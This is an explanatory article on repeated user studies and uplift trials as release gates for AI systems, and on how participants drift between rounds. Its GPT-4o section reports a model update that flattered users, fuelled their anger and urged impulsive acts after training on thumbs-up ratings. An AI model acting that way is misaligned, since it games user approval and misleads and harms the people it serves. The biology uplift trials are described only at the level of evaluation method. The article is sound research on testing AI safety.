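# Repeated user studies as a safety gate for AI systems, and how participants change between rounds

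## User studies as a condition for releasing AI systems

In a user study, researchers record what people do, say or achieve while using a system or judging its output. Companies that build AI systems run user studies for many ordinary reasons, such as learning whether customers like a new feature. A study becomes a safety gate when its result determines whether the company may release the system, must change it, or must add further safeguards. Clinical trials serve a similar purpose for new medicines.

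Unlike a medicine, an AI system usually changes after approval. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launching it. Each update combined adjustments that staff had often tested separately. Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next, so a developer that uses user studies as a safety gate has to repeat them. A cycle is one round of user evaluation of one version. Participants who return for a second cycle may have got used to the system, learnt to rely on it, or become bored, so a safety result can change even when the system has not.

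Most safety tests before a release involve no users. Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, because they are fast and easy to repeat. Benchmarks measure what a model can produce, but not what a person could do with it or how months of use would affect that person. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but together the conversations would gradually change the student's decisions and emotional attachments.

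### What the studies measure

User studies measure four different things: what people think of the system, how well they perform with it, how it affects them over time, and how successfully they make it misbehave.

User opinions are the easiest data to collect. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two answers or send in complaints, and hired raters or specialists score a sample of outputs. Google, for instance, asked specialists to judge whether two of its Gemini products could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions related to weapons of mass destruction. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such studies use raters as measuring instruments, so researchers learn what the raters think of an answer but not what they could have done with it.

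An uplift study addresses that gap by comparing what people can do with an AI system and without it. In its rigorous form it is a randomised controlled trial: chance decides who gets the system, so that a later difference between the groups comes from the system or from luck, and statistics can put limits on the luck. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

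so that 1 means no help and 2 means a doubling. If nobody can do the task unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio infinite, which they treat as a warning that the system has given people an altogether new ability. They also want a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything. The ratio does hide the starting level, since a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both come out as 2. And the word itself is slippery. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses: the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI safety institute has in mind help for people who intend harm, and OpenAI has applied the term to improvements between model versions.

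Effects on users take weeks or months to appear. In *Long-term Measurements* (August 2026), Google researchers Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues called on their field to move from testing text to measuring how people change as they keep using a model. In one of their examples, ten signs of mental distress in a single conversation may reflect curiosity, but ten spread over ten weekly conversations may indicate that the user is at risk. A test confined to single conversations cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers want measures of behavioural change, records of conversations over long periods, and training methods that use both. Some trials of this kind already exist, including a four-week experiment that tracked participants' loneliness and contact with other people. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that participants drop out, that people who know researchers are reading their chats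 may chat differently, and that even the longer trials typically last only weeks. Logs of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting of a trial, but they cannot show that the model caused a change.

Red-team exercises measure how often or how easily people succeed in making a system behave harmfully. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize these exercises for ending as soon as harmful text appears. The exercises rarely compare that text with what the same person could have found through a web search, so a successful attack does not show how much the text would help anyone.

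### An uplift study step by step: the Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether large language models (the systems behind chatbots) help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

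The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone received the same four hours of training in how to use language models, and an independent statistician then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with language models blocked. Over eight weeks and 39 scheduled four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks, without technical guidance from staff. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not, because two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over. The researchers registered their main measure, completion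 of three core tasks, in advance so that they could not choose a more favorable one afterwards.

Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. But participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences, and they tended to get further through the intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled all five tasks, which the researchers added after the fact, put the typical gain at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

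For anyone repeating such a trial, it matters which participants are counted and when they are asked for their opinions. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. This gave success rates of 68.8% with models and 55.3% without on the task where the models seemed to help most, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the remaining participants, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. A pass-or-fail release rule based on significance for that task would therefore have depended on whether these 25 were counted. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think less of the help they were getting, even though newer models had been added, while people without models grew more confident that models would have helped. A developer relying on ratings from those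 two weeks might have concluded that the product was getting worse.

The trial was fairly useful for a release decision if the question was whether mid-2025 models would let many beginners carry out the whole workflow, which they did not. It also showed how rarely beginners succeed without a model, which people had previously had to guess. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' estimates of biological risk drew noticeably closer together once they had seen the result and one another's forecasts.

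Whether the models would have passed a safety gate depends on its threshold. The interval for the main result excludes a fivefold gain, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect, but it does not exclude a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result also cannot establish that later models or models with specialised tools are safe, or that the tested models are safe with experts or more practised users. Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of the worst case. The models were already on the market when participants received them, so the trial could not have delayed their release.

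Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, before anyone announces a new causal effect. This protects readers from false discoveries, but if a release is stopped only when harm is proven, it also lets more systems through. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to detect a worrying effect 95% of the time, and they accept a claim of safety only if the data show that any effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, would replace formal hypothesis tests with detailed descriptions of how people's behaviour changes, arguing that nobody currently uses uplift studies for a "go/no-go" decision.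 If someone does, the approach of Vaccaro and colleagues fits best, because it requires proof that the system is safe.

### Why trials do not fit release schedules

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew lessons from it in an essay on the website of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. A rigorous trial can take many weeks to run, and this one also occupied four people for over a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies could once manage without such trials because models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, and low scores helped rule out danger. Then OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such high scores can't rule out danger, but they also don't establish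 that a beginner could use the knowledge.

Righetti proposes a separate series of trials rather than a trial before every release. They would take place perhaps every six months at first and more often later, and each would cover several models. Companies would still run benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks are still a useful guide to what people can do. Finding people who can run such trials is harder than finding the money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. In a footnote, Righetti also imagines a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, with organisers recruiting new participants and observing their performance as new models come out.

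The proposal works only if a company can at least partly reverse a release. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial result, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Once outsiders have downloaded a model, the company cannot take it back. The proposal also fails if too much is at stake between two trials or the gap between them is too long. In effect, companies would use the trials to decide whether to keep a system in use under its current safeguards, but would still rely on benchmarks for the first release. For this reason, Righetti also wants companies to build stronger safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

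Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift between trials with a statistical model that predicts it from benchmark scores. They would run human trials only as spot checks and when the forecast crosses a threshold. The idea is sensible, but there is little data to fit such a model. Their table of public studies has nine entries, on a mixture of tasks, and four give no uplift figure. Practitioners also report that users' starting skills keep shifting, which changes the human side of the uplift ratio.

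### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings arrive quickly, unlike laboratory results, and OpenAI had them before it released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

OpenAI reported that its automated evaluations before the launch were generally positive. So were the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and the company compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use. But some of its expert testers, experienced staff who talk with each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly warn of sycophancy. No test in the release process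 measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

OpenAI then released the new version because the user data were favourable, even though a few people were uneasy about it. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

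The users in the A/B test presumably did like the model, but their approval was weak evidence that it was fit for release. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A model that has learnt to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer test might have helped if users had grown tired of the flattery. If they had grown attached to it, more weeks of ratings would still have favoured the model, and the company would have needed to measure effects on users directly.

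The testers may have noticed a change because they had worked with earlier versions. The case does not establish that experienced testers judge updates better than large groups of users, because OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts, how many users took part in the A/B test, how long it ran, or how often similar unease about other updates proved unfounded. The company promised to let problems of behaviour and personality block a launch even when A/B results look good, if necessary on the basis of testers' impressions. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a release.

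### Gates in use and gates on paper

In the GPT-4o episode, a documented case of a release gate in use, an A/B test tipped the launch decision. Some of OpenAI's safety evaluations could already block a release at that time, but these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination or deception mainly to track progress.

Anthropic used uplift trials as part of the evidence for deciding which safeguards to apply when it released two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only ordinary internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. In the table that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled, the uplift ratio is 2.5 for Opus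 4 and 1.7 for Sonnet 4, though the Sonnet 4 result was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the two models, lists the trials alongside automated tests, red-teaming and outside assessments. The company had not established that Opus 4 crossed its threshold for help with such weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution and Sonnet 4 with the existing ones. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy weighed the evidence as a whole rather than relying on any single score.

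The same table gives two different ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio was 2.1 in the trial reported in that model's own system card, and 1.5 when Anthropic included the model in the later trial with Opus 4. The two trials may have differed in their participants, their scoring or the exact version of the model, and with groups of eight to ten, chance alone could account for the gap. The figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, which makes it difficult to compare one cycle with the next.

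People still take part in more recent safety evaluations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, lists two uplift trials, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that outside testers contribute to launch decisions. The second card also shows how leaving people out can make a result less conclusive. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the influence campaign's targets were simulated. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to expand its human-run evaluations.

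The practice appears to be uncommon elsewhere. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven leading companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI and Meta had published older ones. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Participants broadly agreed that studies with people produce valuable evidence, and they named time, funding and access to participants as the main obstacles.

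Several other gates have only been proposed. They include numerical uplift thresholds that would require a regulator to review a model, Righetti's six-monthly and continuous trials, and delaying release decisions until there is evidence of long-term effects on users. The proposals also differ on whom to test. Righetti's continuous trial would recruit new participants as models change, so participants would bring no memories or habits from earlier cycles. Vaccaro and colleagues want funders to pay for studies that follow the same users across generations of models. Such studies can show how skill and dependence build up, but they make it harder to tell whether a changed result came from the new model or from the people.

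## What participant drift is

Participant drift is a change in a study's results between rounds that comes from changes in the participants, or in who takes part, rather than from the system. Returning participants may have changed, or the most critical ones may have left, which shifts the average even if nobody has changed their mind. The definition covers both cases because a developer who sees only the final percentage could mistake either for a change in the system.

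Researchers have no settled name for the problem. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) calls one form "evaluation drift", in which people's verdicts on AI models change although the models stay the same. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes changing user proficiency and shifting baselines. Methodologists have older terms for parts of the problem, such as maturation (people change as time passes), testing effects (people change because they have been tested before) and attrition (people drop out).

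### One panel, one system, five cycles

Suppose a developer freezes a chatbot and asks one panel to judge the same set of its replies once a month for five months. The panel flags 12% of the replies as harmful in the first month, then 10%, 9%, 8% and 7%. The chatbot cannot have become safer, because neither it nor the replies changed. If the instructions also stayed the same and the fall is too large to be chance, the panel must have changed.

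Participant drift includes changes from any cause. Some participants may have got used to crude replies through the study itself, while others may have tried rival chatbots at home or read about AI in the news. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer who recruits new participants for the fifth cycle removes the effects of taking part in earlier cycles, but the new recruits have lived through the same five months of news.

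Drift is harder to identify when participants talk with the chatbot instead of judging stored replies. They may learn to phrase their requests differently, which leads an unchanged model to produce different replies. This still counts as drift, because the participants caused the difference. Drift is even harder to identify when the chatbot remembers its users. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which concerns differences in how people respond to chatbots, warns that two people in the same experimental condition may no longer be using equivalent chatbots after hundreds of exchanges. A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether stored memories are part of the system, because if they are, the system has changed even though the underlying model has not.

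Chen and colleagues studied a natural version of this thought experiment on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Among the fourteen pairs with many votes both early and late in the period, the share rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

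These judges became stricter, whereas the imaginary panel became more lenient. Drift can therefore make a gate reject a system that has not got worse or pass one that has not got better. The share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. First-time voters were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. They cannot have learnt their stricter standards by voting on Arena, so they probably learnt them by using other AI systems.

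Arena differs from the thought experiment because its voters wrote their own prompts, and harder prompts could have produced worse answers from the same models. Controlling for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation barely reduced the trend, to 1.57 points a month, but the researchers did not have the text of the prompts. They also identified voters by network address, which several people may share. Voters who chose "both are bad" were rating quality, so the size of the change is not an estimate of how far safety judgements would drift.

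### Why a falling number is ambiguous

In a real safety gate, the system changes between cycles. Suppose one panel tests three versions in order and flags 12% of responses from the first, 9% from the second and 6% from the third. The decline could be due to safer versions, the participants' experience of two earlier cycles, or other changes over the several months of testing. Because all three changed together, the flag rates alone can't show which was responsible.

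If the three influences simply add up, the change from one cycle to the next is

$$\text{change in result} = v + e + d$$

where $v$ is the effect of moving to the next version, $e$ the effect of one more cycle of experience, and $d$ the effect of the time that has passed. The panel's results fix the sum at −3 percentage points, but many combinations give that sum.

| What may have happened | $v$ | $e$ | $d$ | Sum |
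|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each version is safer | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| The versions are equally safe, and the panel has got used to harmful responses | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Each version is more harmful, but the panel has got used to it and people in general have become more tolerant | +1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

The last row is the dangerous one, because the developer would keep releasing worse systems on the basis of improving results. A larger panel would not help, because it would estimate the sum more precisely but leave its parts as uncertain as before. A fourth cycle would not help either, because version, experience and date would all advance together again.

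Chen and colleagues could partly separate experience from date because Arena's voters had arrived at different times and voted at different rates. Within the same calendar month, votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". When the researchers allowed for the number of earlier votes, the trend within voters fell from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month, so most of it remained. This comparison is impossible in a panel whose members all start together and attend every cycle. Even on Arena, the researchers could not tell whether better models or something else that grew over the same months had made people stricter, because the average strength of the competing models rose almost in a straight line with time (a correlation of 0.99).

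Adding the influences up is itself a simplification, because a new version can change how people behave. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, randomly gave 1,893 people one of three image generators and asked them to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using the older DALL-E 2. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, to see what the better model would have achieved if its users had not adapted. With $Q(\text{model}, \text{prompts})$ as the quality of the result, they split the gain into two parts:

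$$\underbrace{Q(\text{new},\text{old})-Q(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{model effect}}+\underbrace{Q(\text{new},\text{new})-Q(\text{new},\text{old})}_{\text{prompting effect}}$$

The model accounted for 51% of the improvement and the users' new prompts for 49%. The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation*, which covers two tasks and 3,750 people, reports that the importance of adaptation depends on the task, and that adaptation accounts for about half the gain when the goal is clear and fixed.

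This adaptation of prompts is part of the model's effect, not participant drift. Each person used only one model and changed their prompts in response to what it could do, and real users would presumably respond in a similar way. A developer who replayed the first cycle's prompts on every later version to eliminate drift would therefore also remove part of the new version's effect. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that could hide about half of the extra help the new version gives.

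### The argument that drift contaminates a gate

The worry about returning participants rests on four premises:

1. Taking part in earlier cycles changes people.
2. The change moves the safety measure.
3. The system's real users do not change in the same way.
4. The gate cannot separate this movement from a change in the system.

If all four are true, a version can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its safety for the people who will use it. The argument covers only changes caused by taking part in the studies, so it is narrower than the definition of participant drift. If a panel becomes stricter because everyone has, its members still resemble real users, although the developer may misread the trend.

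Taking part does not always change people measurably. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports a check on whether familiarity with a survey could explain a rise in ratings of research ideas. Twenty-four people rated the same seven ideas twice, and their ratings rose by an average of 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51). This is evidence against a large effect of repetition in that survey, but the group was small and a moderate rise remains possible. To show that participants in a particular gate don't change enough between rounds to matter, a developer would need a similar check showing that any change lies within a limit fixed beforehand. The check would also have to resemble the gate, since rating ideas twice is a much milder experience than using a chatbot for weeks.

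The evidence of change is clearer when people work with an AI system's advice. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) discusses an experiment by Vicente and colleagues with 86 medical students. Some students trained with a simulated AI that was reliable except on one type of difficult case, where it always made the same mistake. When they later worked alone, these students got 26% of such cases wrong, compared with 1% for students who had trained without the AI. If such students returned for another cycle, they would bring the first system's error with them.

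Some changes in participants do not affect the safety measure. In the Active Site trial, participants with language models came to think less of the models' help, but staff judged success from laboratory samples, which participants' opinions could not directly alter. Comparisons can also be more stable than judgments on a single scale. On Arena in 2024, the stronger of two models won about the same share of decisive votes throughout, while "both are bad" votes on fixed pairs rose by about 14 points. A gate that only compared a new version with the old one would have been much less exposed to this drift, but it could not have established that either version was safe enough. The effect of drift on the decision also depends on the margin between the results and the limit. If a developer allows up to 20% of responses to be flagged, a fall from 12% to 6% leads to the same decision whatever caused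 it, but if the limit is 8%, whether the third version should pass depends on the cause.

Whether the gate can separate the causes depends on the study's design. In the three-version example, it cannot separate them at all. It could partly separate them if the panel judged the first version again in the third cycle, if fresh participants judged the third version alongside the panel, or if people joined at different times. With any of these additions, version, experience and date no longer always change together, but the study requires more money, participants or time.

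### Whose reaction a gate should measure

The premise most open to dispute is that real users do not change in the same way. Many people use a chatbot every day for months. They learn what it does well, stop reading its warnings, and come to trust it or give up on it. A fresh participant has done none of this, and so represents a first-day user. *The User-In-Context Framework* observes that a study built on a single ten-minute conversation fixes exposure close to zero. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (2026), a position paper on interfaces that adapt to their users, criticizes short studies on similar grounds. Habituation, alarm fatigue and the recovery of trust after errors take longer than one session, so people may find an interface unpleasant by the third day even if it worked well for ten minutes, or come to trust one that annoyed them at first.

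If most users are experienced, recruiting new participants for every cycle would make the results easier to compare, but the participants would not represent most users. In that case, the gate should also measure the adaptation that looked like contamination. For example, a warning that works only the first time someone sees it gives little protection in a product people use every day.

The case for experienced participants is even stronger when studying misuse. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One complained that researchers often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they would use a newly launched model after several years of everyone getting better at using AI. A safety decision usually depends on the later ability. If returning participants get more dangerous help in each round because they have become better at asking,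 their improvement may preview the risk after release. Removing that improvement from the results would make the system look safer than it is.

But members of a panel gain experience of the study as well as the system. Most users never complete the same questionnaire five times, earn money for finding faults, or read a hundred harmful replies in an afternoon. A participant who has done these things may react less strongly to the next harmful reply than an ordinary user who sees one a year. The premise is therefore more plausible for changes caused by the study's procedure than for changes caused by using the system as customers do. Participants who use a product at home for a month, with few interruptions from researchers, represent experienced users better than professional raters who have seen every version.

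Even if users adapt as the panel does, their adaptation should not always count in the system's favour. Suppose the panel's job is to detect unsafe medical advice, and it flags 12% of replies in the first cycle and 6% in the third because its members have stopped noticing the errors. Real users may have stopped noticing too. The advice is then at least as dangerous as before, and possibly more so, because fewer people will question it. When the developer relies on participants to detect errors, their standard needs to stay fixed. If the purpose is instead to learn whether users follow the advice, the study is measuring participants' reactions, and a change in those reactions belongs in the result.

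Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about users who become more demanding. If people's needs have really grown, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that, so they recommend reporting one result against a fixed standard and another against current standards. This seems right for a safety gate, provided the developer decides in advance which result can block a release, since otherwise the developer could always pick the more favourable one.

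*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers define the population to which a result should apply, and distinguishes users who are new to AI from those who know it well. Fresh participants, meaning people who missed the earlier rounds, may belong to either group. Someone recruited for the first time in 2026 may have used chatbots for three years, and the harsher newcomers on Arena suggest that fresh participants' standards can also change from one recruitment to the next.

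Choosing the right population does not show why results changed between rounds. An experienced panel may accurately represent today's users, and its results may justify keeping the product on sale, but the developer will not know whether the newest version is safer than the previous one. A release decision often depends on that comparison, because the developer could keep offering the older version.

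### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how to measure adaptation that an average would hide. Their main example is a doctor who makes a series of decisions about different patients, with or without a recommendation from an algorithm. The quality of each decision may depend on whether the doctor has the algorithm's help now and whether they had it before.

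Write $\bar Y_t(\text{past},\text{now})$ for the average outcome of the decision at time $t$, with 1 for help and 0 for no help. "Past" covers every earlier decision, so $\bar Y_t(1,0)$ is the outcome for doctors who have always had help until now and have just lost it. In this shortened notation, the four effects are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Global effect:}\quad \tau_t &= \bar Y_t(1,1)-\bar Y_t(0,0)\\
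\text{Immediate effect:}\quad \delta_t &= \bar Y_t(0,1)-\bar Y_t(0,0)\\
\text{Habituation effect:}\quad \Delta_t &= \bar Y_t(1,1)-\bar Y_t(0,1)\\
\text{Skilling effect:}\quad \lambda_t &= \bar Y_t(1,0)-\bar Y_t(0,0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The global effect compares people who have always had the algorithm's help with people who have never had it. The immediate effect is the difference that help makes on first use. The habituation effect compares long-standing users with first-time users when both have help. It includes every consequence of repeated exposure, even growing skill, so it is broader than habituation in psychology, which is a weakening response. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the help with people who never had it. A negative value means that using the algorithm has made people worse at deciding alone.

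Suppose that at the same point in a trial, doctors who have never had help are right in 70% of cases. Those receiving it for the first time are right in 80%, those who have had it throughout in 74%, and those who have just lost it in 64%. In percentage points, the effects are:

- Global: 74 − 70 = +4
- Immediate: 80 − 70 = +10
- Habituation: 74 − 80 = −6
- Skilling: 64 − 70 = −6

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, +10 − 6 = +4, because the result for first-time users appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

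$$\delta_t+\Delta_t=[\bar Y_t(0,1)-\bar Y_t(0,0)]+[\bar Y_t(1,1)-\bar Y_t(0,1)]=\tau_t$$

The system in this example still helps after repeated use, but less than a test on first-time users would suggest. If a gate required 76% accuracy, the system would pass when tested on fresh participants, who score 80%, and fail when tested on experienced ones, who score 74%. It would also fail in a population with one new user for every three experienced ones, where accuracy would average 75.5%. The developer therefore must decide whose accuracy matters before seeing the results.

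Whether each effect is positive or negative can also suggest a remedy. Immediate harm followed by improvement points to a learning period, which training before real use might shorten. Immediate benefit followed by decline, as in the example, could mean that doctors have begun to accept wrong recommendations or to ignore correct ones. These two problems need opposite corrections. The four numbers cannot distinguish them, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews.

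All four comparisons concern the same point in time, which makes them different from comparing a panel's first and last cycles. Suppose that at the start of the trial doctors had been right in 66% of cases without help and 78% with it, a global effect of 12 points. Since nobody had used the algorithm before, the habituation effect was zero. Later the global effect is 4 points. Wang and Baiocchi divide the change as follows:

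$$\tau_t-\tau_1=(\delta_t-\delta_1)+\Delta_t$$

Here the total change is −8 points. Repeated use of the algorithm accounts for −6, and a smaller immediate effect accounts for the other −2, perhaps because practice has made doctors better on their own, so the algorithm adds less. A developer who followed only the doctors with help would have seen accuracy fall 4 points, from 78% to 74%, and would have underestimated the 6-point loss from repeated use because a general improvement hid part of it.

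Few trials look for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions and found that 51 (18.6%) examined how effects change with repeated exposure or carry over after the help ends, although every trial included people who had used the algorithm more than once. An AI tool searched for the trials and first extracted their details, and one researcher checked and corrected the results by hand, so the count may be slightly off. Most of the trials concerned medicine or general laboratory tasks, and the figure is not an estimate of how often AI developers neglect the problem in safety tests.

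To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which people start and stop receiving help at staggered times. But they assume that the algorithm stays fixed throughout, whereas a gate tests successive versions. By the third cycle, returning participants have used versions 1 and 2. When they and fresh participants both use version 3, the difference between them includes whatever the returning participants learned from earlier versions, such as useful skills, misplaced trust or prompts that no longer work, so it does not measure habituation to version 3 alone. The change in the immediate effect between cycles also includes the difference between versions, mixed with everything else that changed over the same period. The immediate and habituation effects would still add up to the global effect arithmetically, but they would mean something different.

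Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that large language models complicate the framework in other ways, because the models' answers depend on what users write and some models adapt to individual users. A developer can still use the four effects as a list of comparisons to plan for, but cannot assume that estimates from a fixed algorithm apply to a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

### Separating a changed person from a missing tool

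In the worked example, doctors' scores fall 10 points, from 74% to 64%, when the algorithm is removed. Part of that drop comes from losing a useful tool rather than from damage to their ability, just as most people do arithmetic less accurately without a calculator. The evidence that the doctors themselves changed is that they score 6 points lower than doctors who never had help.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make this distinction the basis of what they call the residual human states framework. A residual human state is what a person carries forward after using AI: competence, judgement, readiness to rely on the system, motivation, awareness of one's own ability, acquired biases and a sense of control. Several of these can change at once, in different directions. The framework defines the effect of a history of use, $\Gamma$, by comparing it with another history, $\Gamma^c$, from the same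 starting state $X_0$:

$$\Delta X^{\text{res}}=\Phi(X_0,\Gamma)-\Phi(X_0,\Gamma^c)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the person's state at the end. The comparison is necessary because people also practise, forget and tire without AI. It need not be a life without AI, either. For a safety gate, a developer might compare people who have used three successive versions with people who have used only the latest.

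Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues show why the comparison group matters by reanalysing an experiment by Corbett and Tangen. The 375 participants each held a strong misconception about psychology. One group discussed it with an AI system that tried to correct it, while another had a neutral conversation with an AI system. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the first group than in the second, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two months later the gap was 20.8 points, so the effect seemed to have shrunk by almost 16 points.

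Only 6 of those points came from people in the corrected group returning to their old belief. The other 9.8, about 62% of the change, came from the neutral group, whose belief had weakened without any correction. Part of that decline may be a statistical artefact, because the experimenters had selected each person's most strongly held misconception, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme when people answer again. A fifth of the neutral group was also missing after two months, and under other assumptions about what the dropouts believed, the neutral group's share of the change ranged from 39% to 64%.

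A comparison group can also drift. In an uplift study, if the advantage of people with AI shrinks, the system may have become less useful to them, or people without it may have caught up. The difference between the groups doesn't show which has happened, so developers need to report each group's results in every cycle.

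## Habituation and the wearing off of novelty

Psychologists use "habituation" more narrowly than Wang and Baiocchi do. *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function* (Schmid, Wilson and Rankin, 2015) defines it as a progressive decrease in the response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to tired muscles or dulled senses. For example, someone with a loud clock in the bedroom stops noticing the ticking, though their hearing has not changed. In a user study, the repeated stimulus could be a warning, a compliment or a crude joke.

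### Telling habituation from similar changes

Fatigue can also weaken a panel's reactions, but it affects reactions to everything, even things participants have never seen before. Learning changes what a cue means to people. Someone who ignores a smoke alarm because it goes off whenever they make toast has learned that it is a poor sign of fire. Habituation is a very simple kind of learning, but it requires no such discovery. A new product attracts curiosity and goodwill that fade as it becomes familiar. This novelty effect concerns the whole experience of using something new, and it can also make early ratings too low, because beginners are clumsy.

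The smoke alarm example corresponds to what laboratory studies call extinction, in which a learned response fades because the signal no longer predicts anything. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* distinguishes this from habituation, in which an unlearned response to something new fades.

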